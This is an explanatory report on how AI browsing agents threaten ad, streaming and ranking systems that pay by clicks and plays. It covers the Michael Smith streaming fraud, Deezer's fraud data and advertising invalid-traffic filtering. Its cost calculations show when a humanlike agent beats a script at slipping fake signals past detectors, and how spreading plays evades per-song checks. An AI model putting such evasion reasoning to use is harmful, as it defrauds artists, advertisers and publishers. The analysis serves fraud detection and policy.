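# Whether engagement-based payment and ranking systems survive humanlike AI agents

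## How clicks and plays decide who gets paid, and what AI agents change

Engagement-based allocation means dividing money, visibility or influence according to recorded actions such as clicks, views, plays, likes, votes and time spent on a page. The company running the service treats each recorded action, called an engagement signal, as evidence that a person paid attention. Advertising, music streaming and the ranking of posts, videos and products all work this way, and AI developers train models on many of the same records.

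Consumer software can now produce these signals through an ordinary browser. In an AI browsing agent, a language model reads web pages and decides what to click, type and scroll. Examples include Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the Comet browser from the search company Perplexity. Most people use these agents for tasks such as booking a hotel or comparing prices, which still produces clicks and page views. Other people run agents specifically to produce clicks.

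### From an action to a payment

Suppose a news site, called the publisher in the trade, rents out space for a running shoe advertisement through an advertising network. When a reader clicks the advertisement, the browser first calls the network's server, which logs the click, charges the shoe seller a price set by auction, credits the publisher with a share and sends the browser on to the shop. If the price is $2 and the publisher's share is $1, a publisher who fakes a click gains $1 and the shoe seller loses $2, unless the network classes the click as invalid traffic under industry rules and doesn't bill for it.

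A play on a streaming service moves money differently, because no single payer sits behind it. Under the pro-rata rule, the service pools its subscription money and pays each artist in proportion to plays:

payment = pool × (artist's plays ÷ all plays)

With a pool of $1 million and 250 million plays, each play earns 0.4 cents. Someone who adds a million fake plays collects about $3,984. The pool stays the same size, so the money comes from the other artists, who each lose about 0.4% of their payment. Losses this small are hard to notice, which helps explain how the musician Michael Smith could have collected more than $10 million with automated plays, as US prosecutors alleged in 2024.

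Votes don't earn anyone money directly, but they raise a post's position, which brings real viewers. Reddit's code, while it was public, ranked popular posts by adding the base-10 logarithm of a post's net votes to its submission time in seconds divided by 45,000. A tenfold increase in votes therefore offset twelve and a half hours of age, and the first ten votes lifted a post as far as the next ninety. Someone who controlled ten accounts could thus greatly affect a post's ranking in its first few minutes. Video services that rank by predicted watch time have a related weakness, since fake views change the model's predictions about real people's tastes.

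All three systems assume that producing the signal takes a person some time. Spotify counts a play after 30 seconds, so an hour of listening yields at most 120 plays, worth 48 cents at the rate above. Hardly anyone could hire a listener for that. Scripts removed the labour cost long ago, and workshops where one worker tends racks of phones cut it sharply, but both tended to leave traces that filters could detect. In practice, the systems have relied on the weaker assumption that a visit which looks human probably took up some person's time. Osmonbekov (2026) similarly argues in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* that ad impressions, sales funnels and page-view statistics all assume a human visitor.

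### Inside an AI browsing agent

An agent works in a loop. Suppose its user asks for a 27-inch monitor under $200 with free returns. A controlling program first captures the page as a screenshot, a text outline of the links, buttons and fields, or both. The outline often comes from the accessibility tree, a structure that browsers build for screen readers. The program then sends the language model the task, the captured page and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs one action in a fixed format, such as clicking element 14, typing certain words into field 3, scrolling down, or stopping to report. The program carries out that action in the browser, through an automation interface or simulated mouse and keyboard input, and the loop repeats with the updated page. A shopping task can take dozens of rounds, each of which requires a call to the model.

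A script has no such loop. It follows steps written in advance, such as opening a particular address, pressing a button with a particular label and waiting 31 seconds. It is nearly free to run, but it breaks when the site moves the button, and a thousand copies behave almost identically. An agent can handle an unexpected pop-up or layout, and two runs of the same task may take different routes. Agents cost far more per click, though, and whether a fake signal earns enough to cover the extra cost depends on the system.

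Where the browser runs also affects how easily a website can detect an agent. Muse works in a cloud computer that Meta operates. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that 99.3% of requests in a sample of its traffic came from data-centre networks, according to the detection company DataDome. Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome runs in the user's own browser and shares its network address and logged-in accounts, so a website has far fewer signs that an agent is acting.

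In either case the agent uses a real browser, which runs the page's JavaScript, the code that loads advertisements and reports views and clicks to analytics services. The agent therefore creates engagement signals as a by-product of whatever it does. Most crawlers fetch only the page's text and markup, so they can take a publisher's content and add load to its servers without creating any engagement signals.

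### Who stands behind a non-human visit

*The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), from HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, distinguishes between training crawlers, which collect pages in bulk to build models; AI scrapers, which fetch current prices or news to answer somebody's question; and agents, which navigate, fill in forms and buy things. For engagement-based allocation, agents also need to be divided by purpose. Delegated agents do tasks that real people asked for, while fraudulent agents exist to produce engagement signals or commit some other fraud.

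Delegated agents can act for people who really intend to buy. The analytics service Microsoft Clarity studied 5.2 million agent sessions over a few weeks ending in September 2026. A quarter of them reached a checkout page and a fifth submitted a form, according to Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*. HUMAN's October count looks much less commercial, with 85% of agent requests going to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*. Part of the gap arises because Clarity counts sessions and HUMAN counts requests. A session that loads forty pages and ends at checkout is one checkout session out of one for Clarity, and perhaps one checkout request out of forty for HUMAN.

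There is also evidence of fraudulent agents, though less of it. HUMAN's researchers looked at traffic from exposed installations of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, and found that some were faking referral traffic. They attached invented social-media tags to their requests so that a site's analytics would record visitors arriving from posts. The researchers also watched a user of an AI browser try eleven payment cards and then switch to redeeming loyalty points. A shopper's agent that browses, logs in and pays can follow much the same path through a site as a card thief's agent.

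An agent's purpose is also independent of whether it tells websites that it is automated. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs sorts agents into self-disclosing good agents, non-disclosing good agents and malicious ones. Muse falls in the second group, since it appears to websites as a Chrome browser. Of the sessions that Arkose judged legitimate between July and September 2026, 97.7% carried no verified identity, so a rule that equates concealment with fraud would flag many ordinary customers.

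### How much traffic is automated, and how much is agents

Published estimates of automated traffic run from about a third to well over half, largely because they are shares of different totals. When a person opens a page, the browser requests the page and dozens of images, fonts and scripts, while a simple crawler may request only the page. Bots therefore make up a larger share of page requests than of all requests. Both kinds of estimate exist for Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of the web. Osmonbekov gives the bot share of its page requests, and TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives the share of its requests of every type. eWeek's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* reports an estimate by the security company Thales. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* counts visits to the sites that use its tracking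 service. Packer, who sells bot detection, counts only visitors whose browsers run JavaScript, the group that can trigger most engagement signals.

| Count | Base | Period | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, in Osmonbekov | Requests for web pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare, in TechnologyChecker | All web requests | July to September 2026 | 35.5% |
| Thales, in eWeek | Web traffic that Thales observed | 2025 | 53% |
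| Known Agents | Visits to more than 5,000 sites | Rolling | 35% |
| Packer | 9.8 million visitors running JavaScript | 30 days to late November 2026 | 44% |

Almost none of this traffic comes from AI browsing agents. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare blog post, that "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold in 2026, but the majority they cite counts all non-human traffic, including search crawlers and simple scripts. Packer found that agents made up 0.2% of visitors, or about one in 300 after excluding other bots.

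Agent traffic is growing very fast from a very small base. HUMAN reported that it grew 7,851% in 2025, or roughly eightyfold. By December it had reached 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which is only one part of automated traffic. Over the whole year, training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic and scrapers 31.9%, leaving about 0.6% for agents. Growth has since picked up again. Rijo reports that HUMAN's total for October 2026 was 2.6 times September's and about eight times August's, and that Meta and OpenAI products sent 89% of it, with Muse alone sending 59%. DataDome's count of requests from agent-driven browsers rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September. AI systems of all types made nearly 25 billion requests over the quarter, so September's count was still well under 1% of an average month's total.

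Most counts of automated traffic come from companies that sell protection against bots, and their customers are sites that already worried about bots. Packer acknowledges this about his own sample and Cloudflare's. This bias probably inflates the measured share of automated traffic. Undeclared agents lower it, because an agent that nobody recognises is counted as human. HUMAN identifies agents from behavioural signals, the name a browser gives and data from some site owners, but it concedes that self-reported names are unreliable.

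*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from the security company Cequence that shows how an undeclared agent can be detected. One stream of traffic to a telecom carrier grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, passed two-step verification, read bills and put phones in the basket, all while appearing to be an ordinary desktop browser. When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but almost all of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as one operator's fleet would. An agent running in a customer's own browser would have updated at the same pace as other customers.

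Counts can also overstate agent traffic. Over one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent, and every one was an attempt to log in with stolen passwords. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week. Counting visits by name alone can therefore produce an error larger than the true number. Packer's low figure is more reliable because his service looks at how the browser behaves. Even if it recognised only one agent in five, the true share would be about 1%.

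### How to read a detector's accuracy

A detector usually gives each visitor a suspicion score, and the site picks a cut-off above which it blocks or challenges the visitor, or declines to pay. The false-positive rate is the share of real people the detector wrongly flags. ROC-AUC summarises performance over every possible cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen agent gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

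Suppose three agents score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent has the higher score in eight of the nine possible agent-person pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a cut-off at 0.65, the site catches two agents and flags no people. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 catches the third agent but also flags one of the three people.

When agents are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag more people than agents. At Packer's ratio of one agent in 300, 30,000 visitors would include 100 agents and 29,900 people. A detector that catches 90% of agents at a 1% false-positive rate would flag 90 agents and 299 people, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. If agents grew to a tenth of visitors, about nine in ten of its flags would be right. A high ROC-AUC does not show that a detector avoids this problem, because it averages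 over cut-offs that no site would use. A site that cannot risk insulting its customers needs to know what share of agents the detector catches when it flags one person in a thousand. False-positive rates can be much higher in practice. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detectors wrongly flagged 7% to 15% of genuine traffic.

### Three tests of survival

Whether engagement-based payment and ranking survive AI agents depends on the test. Three tests cover most of what advertisers, artists and users could want: whether engagement still tracks human interest, faking it loses money, and real people can still take part.

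Tracking means that a rise in clicks or plays still predicts that more people want the thing. A delegated agent that opens forty product pages for one buyer inflates page views fortyfold, and its time on each page doesn't measure anyone's attention. But its click on a sponsored link may predict a sale better than a bored reader's click does. Even if agents cast only 1% of all votes and barely change the totals, the ranking of a new post with twelve votes can be entirely fake.

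Faking loses money when the value of a counted click or play to the faker, multiplied by the chance that the system counts it, is less than the cost of producing it. Suppose a humanlike click costs five cents in model calls, accounts and network access. A publisher who earns a dollar a click then profits from faking unless the ad network rejects at least 95% of the fakes. At 0.4 cents a play, spending the same five cents loses money even with no filter, unless it produces at least thirteen plays. Some fakers want something other than payment. A rival who clicks on a competitor's advertisements to use up the budget gains even if the network pays no publisher, and only a refund to the advertiser undoes the damage.

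Each measure that protects the other two makes taking part harder. A lower cut-off reduces *p* but flags more people, and an identity check excludes people who lack the required document or phone, or who would rather not show it. It is also unclear whether a person who acts through an agent is taking part. HUMAN's customers blocked 21.9% of agent traffic in August 2026, a record at the time, and some of those agents were presumably shopping for someone.

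## When faking engagement pays: the case of music streaming

On a subscription streaming service, someone who runs a fake listener pays a monthly fee and collects royalties on whatever the account plays. Over a month, the account makes a profit when

plays × payout per play × (1 − share of plays caught) > subscription + running costs

A streaming service catches a play when it judges the play fraudulent and leaves it out of the royalty calculation. The running costs of faking plays include computers, network access, songs to play and the labour of opening accounts.

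Suppose a subscription costs $11 a month, a play pays 0.4 cents and there are no running costs. An account that fakes plays then needs 2,750 counted plays a month, or about 92 a day, to break even. At three minutes a song, that takes a little over four and a half hours a day, which some real subscribers reach by leaving music on while they work. If the service catches half the plays, the account needs more than nine hours a day. But a play counts after 30 seconds, so an automated account running nonstop could fit in 2,880 plays a day and gross about $346 a month. The service would have to catch 97% of those plays to make the account lose money.

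### What Michael Smith's accounts earned

The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), includes a 2017 email in which Smith, of Cornelius, North Carolina, calculated his income from fake streams. He had 52 cloud-computing accounts and ran 20 streaming accounts on each, for a total of 1,040. Each streaming account could play about 636 songs a day, which made 661,440 plays in total. At half a cent per play, he expected to earn $3,307 a day, or $99,216 a month.

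Each account would therefore gross about $95 a month, while its subscription would cost roughly $11 or less. With no other costs, the services would have had to reject more than 88% of the plays before an account lost money. The accounts weren't imitating human listening, since they played 636 tracks a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock.

Smith's estimate of the payout was probably too high. In February 2024 he boasted that his music had generated over 4 billion streams and $12 million since 2019, which works out at 0.3 cents a play. At that rate an account would gross $57, and a rejection rate of 81% would be enough to wipe out the profit. But that average may include plays that the services refused to pay for. It would also be 0.3 cents if the services rejected 40% of plays and paid half a cent for each of the rest, so we can't tell from the totals alone whether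 the services paid little per play or rejected many plays.

Smith's costs were small next to his income. He usually bought family plans, which cost less per person, and from 2020 to 2023 he moved $1.3 million of royalties into debit cards that paid for the accounts. Subscriptions probably took about an eighth of the $10 million or more that prosecutors alleged he took. The company that supplied his songs received 15% of streaming revenue or $2,000 a month, whichever was more. Smith also paid people in the United States and abroad to type in thousands of registrations. AI browsing agents fill in forms well, so they could reduce this cost.

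### Why he needed hundreds of thousands of songs

Streaming services look for songs whose play counts don't fit their apparent popularity. Smith understood this early on, writing to a conspirator in May 2019, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down". He therefore needed enough songs that none would stand out.

In one month of 2023 his accounts produced 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). A single unknown song with that many plays would have drawn attention immediately. Spread across 200,000 songs, they come to about 400 plays each, which is unremarkable for an obscure track in a month.

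Smith couldn't get that many songs from musicians. His own catalogue was small, so he tried using a music publicist's catalogue and then selling fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties. Neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company, which agreed the next year to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. The songs had randomly generated names, including "Zygotic Washstands", and he credited them to artists such as "Calorie Event".

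Smith used AI-generated music but much simpler software to play it. His macros, which are short programs, played songs continuously in browser tabs. Spreading the plays across many songs hid them from checks on individual songs, but it didn't disguise accounts that never stopped listening, or a single owner collecting money on a catalogue larger than any musician could write. At his 2017 rate of plays per account, 80.9 million plays a month would have taken about 4,200 such accounts.

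### Who noticed, and what happened to him

Several companies saw signs of fraud years before anyone halted Smith's payments. In March 2018 a distributor, which delivers recordings to streaming services and passes on the royalties, told him that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse. In October it said it had received reports from several services and planned to remove all his releases. Smith began faking plays of AI-made songs that month. In March 2019 one of the platforms told another distributor that it believed he was committing fraud, but in June Smith put his income at about $110,000 a month. In March and April 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes one type of songwriter royalty in the United States, halted its payments to him. Prosecutors charged him in 2024.

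The way royalties are paid helps explain the delay. Each play earned Smith a share of two pools, one for songwriters and one for recordings, and the money reached him through the licensing collective, other rights organisations and the distributors. Any one of them could stop paying him while the others continued.

He also denied everything and demanded proof each time. In 2023 his representatives insisted that he was the human author of his songs and complained that the collective wouldn't document any manipulation. A company has a good reason to withhold its evidence, since the evidence would show a faker what to change. But when a filter wrongly flags an honest musician, withholding the evidence leaves the musician with little to respond to.

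Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him on 6 October to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

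Prosecutors wanted a term closer to four years. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, reports that Smith's lawyers asked for no prison time, arguing in part that the scheme had little effect on any artist or songwriter. The pro-rata rule does make each loss tiny, but together the losses equal everything the faker took. Koeltl called the fraud "extremely serious" and stressed how long it had lasted.

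A penalty adds another cost to the break-even condition, equal to its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it. That chance has been low. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people saw little legal risk in faking plays. Smith's conviction was the first of its kind in the United States, although Denmark had already prosecuted a case. His sentence should worry other Americans who run large schemes under their own names, but it probably matters much less to someone who operates from a country that rarely cooperates with US prosecutors.

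### Fake plays on Deezer

Smith needed a contract with an AI company to get his songs, but anyone can now make songs with music generators such as Suno and Udio. The French streaming service Deezer has tracked such uploads since early 2025. Its software examines the audio of each new track for signs that it was entirely AI-generated, and Deezer separately checks plays for manipulation. The 2025 figures below come from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*. The 2026 figures come from Deezer (2026), Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

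| Date | AI-made tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% |
| Later in 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% |
| January 2026 | About 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

The number of other tracks has stayed at roughly 75,000 to 95,000 a day throughout, so AI-made music has added to the usual supply without visibly replacing it. Few of the AI-made tracks find an audience. They received about 0.5% of plays on Deezer in 2025, when the service was getting 30,000 of them a day, and Deezer has since put their share at 1% to 3%.

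Deezer judged up to 85% of plays on AI-made tracks fraudulent in 2025, depending on the month, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. It pays no royalties on the fraudulent plays it detects. Together, the two rates imply that most of the detected fraud was on music that Deezer had not tagged as fully AI-made. Even if AI-made tracks had 3% of all plays and 85% of those were fraudulent, the fraudulent ones would make up about 2.6% of all plays, or less than a third of the fraud Deezer detected. If AI-made tracks had 1% of plays, their share of the fraud would be about a tenth. Something like 6% or 7% of plays on the other music were fraudulent.

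Musicians who wanted to look popular probably bought many of those other plays. WIPO notes that companies selling bot plays present them as a legitimate way to grow an artist's brand. These companies earn their fees whether or not a streaming service pays royalties on the plays. Musicians may also be willing to spend more on plays than they earn in royalties, hoping that higher counts will attract real listeners. A filter that only withholds royalties therefore does little to discourage sellers or buyers.

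Deezer's policy also raises the 85% figure. Since 2025 it has kept AI-made tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so its real subscribers rarely come across them, and fake plays make up a larger share of the total. A service that recommended the same tracks would get more genuine plays and so a lower fraud rate from the same number of fakes. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. One track in a large collection may account for very few plays, but a service that treated any play of an AI-made song as suspicious would suspect most of these people.

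Deezer's percentages leave out the fraud it missed. If 100 of a service's 1,000 plays are fake and it catches 80, it reports a fraud rate of 8%. It would report the same rate if 400 were fake and it caught 80. In the first case it catches 80% of fakes, and an account that grosses $95, like those in Smith's estimate, keeps $19. In the second it catches 20%, and the account keeps $76. Both amounts cover an $11 subscription, so with a reported rate of 8%, faking could pay modestly or very well.

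Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. Deezer's peak figure for fraud on AI-made tracks rose from 70% to 85% during 2025, which could reflect more fraud or better detection. If fakers switched to a method that Deezer's detectors missed, the reported rate would fall.

AI-made tracks keep arriving even though Deezer refuses to pay for most of their plays. One likely reason is that distributors send the same track to many services at once. Smith collected from Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music, and an uploader who earns enough elsewhere doesn't need to earn anything on Deezer. In July 2026 Deezer also began deleting fully AI-made tracks that people had tried to profit from with fake plays, and those that nobody had played for at least six months, according to *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* on the Hungarian site PCWPlus. Deletion makes it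 harder to build up a large stock of songs and spread plays thinly across them, but it would have hurt Smith more in 2018, when songs were harder to replace.

### When a humanlike agent is worth its cost

Unlike a macro, an AI browsing agent requires paid model calls in every round. Developers pay for these calls by the token, a fragment of a word. Suppose a session takes ten rounds, and in each the program sends the model 4,000 tokens and gets 100 back. With a small model priced at $0.25 per million tokens sent and $2 per million returned, the session would cost 1.2 cents. With a large model priced at $3 and $15, it would cost 13.5 cents.

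The signals have to earn enough to cover those costs. The table below uses 0.4 cents for a song play and $1 for an advertising click, which is the publisher's share in the running shoe example. For a display view (one appearance of an ad on a page), it assumes the advertiser pays $2 per thousand and the publisher keeps half.

| Signal | Faker's income for each counted signal | Needed to cover a 1.2-cent session | Needed to cover a 13.5-cent session |
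|---|---|---|---|
| Display view | 0.1 cents | 12 views | 135 views |
| Song play | 0.4 cents | 3 plays | 34 plays |
| Advertising click | $1 | 1 click in 83 sessions | 1 click in 7 sessions |

Covering the cost isn't enough to make an agent worth using, because a script that earns the same money is cheaper. The agent has to get more signals past the filter, and enough of them to pay for the model:

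signals × payout × (share caught with a script − share caught with an agent) > cost of model calls

Suppose a session loads 20 display advertisements, together worth 2 cents to the publisher. An agent running on the small model would have to reduce the share of sessions caught by 60 percentage points, say from 90% to 30%, to be more profitable than a script. An agent running on the large model could never be more profitable, because the session costs more than all 20 views are worth. If the session instead ends in a $1 click, the agent would need to reduce the share caught by only 1.2 points with the small model and 13.5 with the large one. Someone faking display views will therefore usually stick with scripts, while someone faking expensive clicks has good reason to pay for an agent.

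Outside publishers earn nothing from ad clicks on a search engine's own results page, so the main motive for faking those clicks is to drain a rival's advertising budget. If a rival pays $2 a click, a competitor can spend between 1.2 and 13.5 cents to cost the rival $2, as long as the search engine counts the click.

Running an agent on a music service costs little, but an account like Smith's, which plays 636 songs a day, looks suspicious however naturally the agent moves the pointer. Once the agent has started a playlist, the songs play without further calls to the model, so one session a day might be enough. That costs 36 cents a month with the small model and about $4 with the large one, compared with gross earnings of $95 for the account. To cover its cost, the agent would need to reduce the share of plays caught by only about 0.4 percentage points with the small model and 4 with the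 large one. But to pass for a real listener, the account has to play far fewer songs, which greatly reduces its earnings.

Suppose every subscriber pays $10 and the service puts 70% of that into a royalty pool, which it divides pro rata by streams. The average account then generates $7 in royalties. A fake account that streams as much as the average subscriber, and plays only the faker's songs, costs $10 and earns the faker $7. To break even, it has to stream about 43% more than average, even if the service never detects it.

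Discounts weaken this protection. Suppose they lower the average subscriber's payment to $6 a month. The average account then generates $4.20, or about 35 plays a day at 0.4 cents. If a family plan for six costs $16, each place on it costs $2.67, so a fake family member with average listening makes $1.53 a month. A daily session with the small model reduces this profit to $1.17, and one with the large model turns it into a loss of about $2.50. A stolen account has no subscription cost, so the faker could keep nearly all of the $4.20.

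Even where humanlike listening is profitable, earning $1 million a year at $1.17 per account per month takes about 71,000 accounts. Based on Smith's own estimate and $11 subscriptions, fewer than a thousand of his accounts would have earned that much. So if a service forces fake accounts to listen like ordinary people, either by detecting heavy accounts or by limiting the payout from any one account, the same fraud needs about 70 times as many accounts. The fraudster has to open and pay for each one, and each gives the service another chance to notice that they belong to the same person.

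## How advertising filters invalid traffic, and what audits have found

In web advertising, several companies share the decision about which views to pay for, whereas a streaming service decides by itself which plays to pay for. One company may recognise a visitor as a bot while another shows it an advertisement and a third bills for the view, so a faker's chance of getting paid depends on how well the companies work together.

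Many of these companies follow rules from the Media Rating Council, a US industry body that accredits firms that measure audiences and advertising. The council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) defines invalid traffic as activity that fails certain quality or completeness criteria, or that otherwise isn't legitimate traffic that should be counted. General invalid traffic is the kind that firms can find by routine means, such as lists of known bots and simple checks. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes advanced analysis, evidence from several places or a lot of human work to find. Because the division depends on how hard the traffic is to find, it shifts over time. For example, when the industry adds a disguised bot to a shared list, that bot's visits become general invalid traffic.

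Google's *About invalid traffic* defines invalid traffic mainly by motive, as traffic that "doesn't represent genuine interest in your business". Clicks by a person can therefore be invalid, for example if the person is paid to click or wants to raise a rival's advertising costs. The Council also excludes click farms, so the two definitions mostly agree about people and ordinary bots. Both are harder to apply to an AI agent that visits a shop for someone who wants to buy something.

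### One impression, from bid to bill

When someone opens a web page with space for an advertisement, the publisher's selling platform sends a bid request describing the space and the visitor to buying platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers. The request may include the visitor's network address and the browser's self-reported name, but the industry's protocol recommends these fields without requiring them. Either platform can check them against a list of known bots or a verification company's database before going ahead. DoubleVerify and HUMAN both build such databases from invalid traffic they have already seen.

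The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains why the Council doesn't require this pre-bid check and advises caution about blocking. An operator whose bots stop receiving ads learns that they were detected and can run more tests to find out how. A platform can avoid alerting the operator by serving the ad anyway and marking the impression invalid in its own records.

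Once the ad loads, code from a measurement firm records details such as the network address, browser and referring page. An accredited firm must then check every impression for general invalid traffic. It compares the browser's name with the trade group IAB Tech Lab's Spiders and Bots List, and the address with a list of data centres not expected to send human traffic. It also looks for browsers that can't display images, and for requests that come too fast or at suspiciously regular intervals. The firm removes impressions that fail these checks from the counts used to charge advertisers.

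The Council encourages firms to look for sophisticated invalid traffic but does not require it, and accredits firms for it separately. Analysts combine evidence from many impressions to find hijacked home computers, falsified locations or crawlers posing as people, and some detectors also examine pointer movement and scrolling. Firms disclose only a campaign-wide total of what they remove, because itemizing it would help fraudsters work out the detection method. They have 14 days after a campaign ends to make these deductions, according to the trade site PPC Land.

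Firms sometimes can't tell whether an impression is valid. Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli (2024) note in *2024 IVT Interim Updates*, a Council memo, that privacy protections can hide the address or browser details. Firms must report such impressions as unknown, without assuming they are valid. They must also publish a decision rate, the share of impressions on which they had enough information to decide. If a firm can judge 85 of 100 impressions and finds 5 invalid, its decision rate is 85%, and the true number of invalid impressions could be from 5 to 20 even if it made no mistakes. Fakers can hide the same details on purpose, so Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli ask firms to separate privacy limits from evasion where they can.

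Google doesn't charge for invalid clicks that it finds before the billing cycle ends. For those it finds later, it gives a credit "when appropriate and possible". Advertisers can request an investigation of the previous 60 days, but Google won't tell them which clicks it judged invalid. The Council's audits cover measurement but not billing, so even a correct classification doesn't guarantee that the advertiser gets the money back.

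### Ads served to bots that announced themselves

In March 2025 the advertising analysis company Adalytics published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, an outside test of these filters. It obtained records from three harmless web crawlers. One belongs to HTTP Archive, which archives web pages, another to URLScan.io, which scans pages for security purposes, and the third to a vendor that Adalytics didn't name. The records covered more than two million websites over seven years. Every visitor was known to be a bot, so Adalytics didn't need its own detector, and the saved ad code often showed which companies had handled an ad.

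Ad companies served these crawlers ads from thousands of brands, in some cases since at least 2020. HTTP Archive's crawler identifies itself, and its name has been on the Spiders and Bots List since 2013, but it still received ads, sometimes while running in Google's own data centres. US Navy ads reached declared bots even though the ads' code referred to DoubleVerify's bot-avoidance service. Some publishers consistently showed HTTP Archive's crawler no ads, so filtering it out was evidently possible.

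Adalytics also examined a tool that Integral Ad Science, another verification company, provides to publishers. The tool labelled declared bots as valid human traffic 17% of the time, and undeclared bots 77% of the time. In some cases it labelled the same page view both valid and invalid. In others it correctly identified a bot, but the bot still received ads from advertisers who appeared to use Integral Ad Science's protection.

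The crawl records show that ads reached bots, but not whether advertisers paid for them. For that, Adalytics relied on its clients' delivery logs and invoices, which it says suggest that ad companies billed for impressions served to declared bots. Whether advertisers paid matters because a platform that serves an ad to a bot and later deletes the impression has followed the Media Rating Council's rules. In its reply of 11 April 2025, the Council suggested that such deliberate serving might account for a large majority of what Adalytics saw.

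The Council also defended the verification companies, saying that DoubleVerify and HUMAN supply information about visitors, while the buying and selling platforms decide whether to serve an ad and may ignore the information or check only part of it. The Council's audits had never covered the publisher tool behind the 17% and 77% figures or Integral Ad Science's service for checking visitors before a bid. The Council added that Adalytics presents itself as a competitor of many of the companies it writes about and has no accreditation.

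This reply explains how a correctly identified bot could still receive an ad, but it is less convincing about bots that identify themselves. The Council's reason for not blocking bots is that blocking teaches evaders what to change, but HTTP Archive's crawler isn't trying to evade anyone. The Council itself wrote that platforms could apply the public lists directly with minimal risk. The Council hadn't tested each of Adalytics' examples. It thought the verification companies probably had records of how they classified each one, and encouraged them to share these with clients and perhaps the public. Comparing those records with the invoices would show how much advertisers lost.

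None of the three crawlers was a language-model agent or was built to make money from ads. They tested only the easier cases, in which a bot either identifies itself or makes little effort to look human. A filter that misses most undeclared crawlers would presumably do no better against an agent using an ordinary browser on a home computer. The two sides largely agree on this, since the Council considers it very likely that a material amount of sophisticated invalid traffic goes undetected.

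### Whether a delegated agent's visit should count

Verification firms count self-identified AI crawlers as general invalid traffic, PPC Land reports. DoubleVerify saw general invalid traffic rise 86% in the second half of 2024 from a year earlier, and linked part of the increase to AI tools. The same list-based check would also remove an AI agent that identified itself, even if it was shopping on behalf of a person ready to buy.

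Filters would treat other agents doing the same errand differently. Meta's Muse appears to websites as Chrome but runs from a data centre, so its visits might fail an address check. The 2020 standard makes an exception for legitimate browsing through virtual machines, which could cover Muse if a measurement firm interpreted it broadly. An agent in the user's own browser doesn't identify itself as a bot or use a data-centre address, so its ad views will probably count. Publishers may therefore earn the full price for ads shown to agents that don't identify themselves, but they earn nothing for ads shown to agents that do.

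Suppose an agent looks for a hotel, loads 20 pages with three ads each, clicks one sponsored listing and books the room. If the measurement firm excludes the agent, it leaves out all 60 views and the click. The 2020 standard also forbids firms to credit a sale to an ad on the basis of invalid traffic, so the hotel's ad gets no credit for the booking it produced. If the firm counts the agent as a person, advertisers pay for 60 ad views even though no person saw the ads. Counting the click and the booking but not the views would avoid both errors, but the firm would have to recognise the agent to do that.

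The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (8 July 2026) lists "agentic validity", meaning ad exposure through an agent with a human involved, among the grey areas in measuring invalid traffic. Another is what the Council calls publisher collateral damage, in which AI companies' scraping raises a site's rate of invalid traffic and so may put off advertisers.

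In July the Council expected to finish its new standards in phases through 2026 and early 2027. On 10 November it announced that the first draft would go out for public comment in the first quarter of 2027 and the second by the middle of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*). The drafts will cover invalid traffic and also ads inside chatbots, which the July document hadn't mentioned. Since these are dates for drafts, binding rules on agents are unlikely before late 2027.

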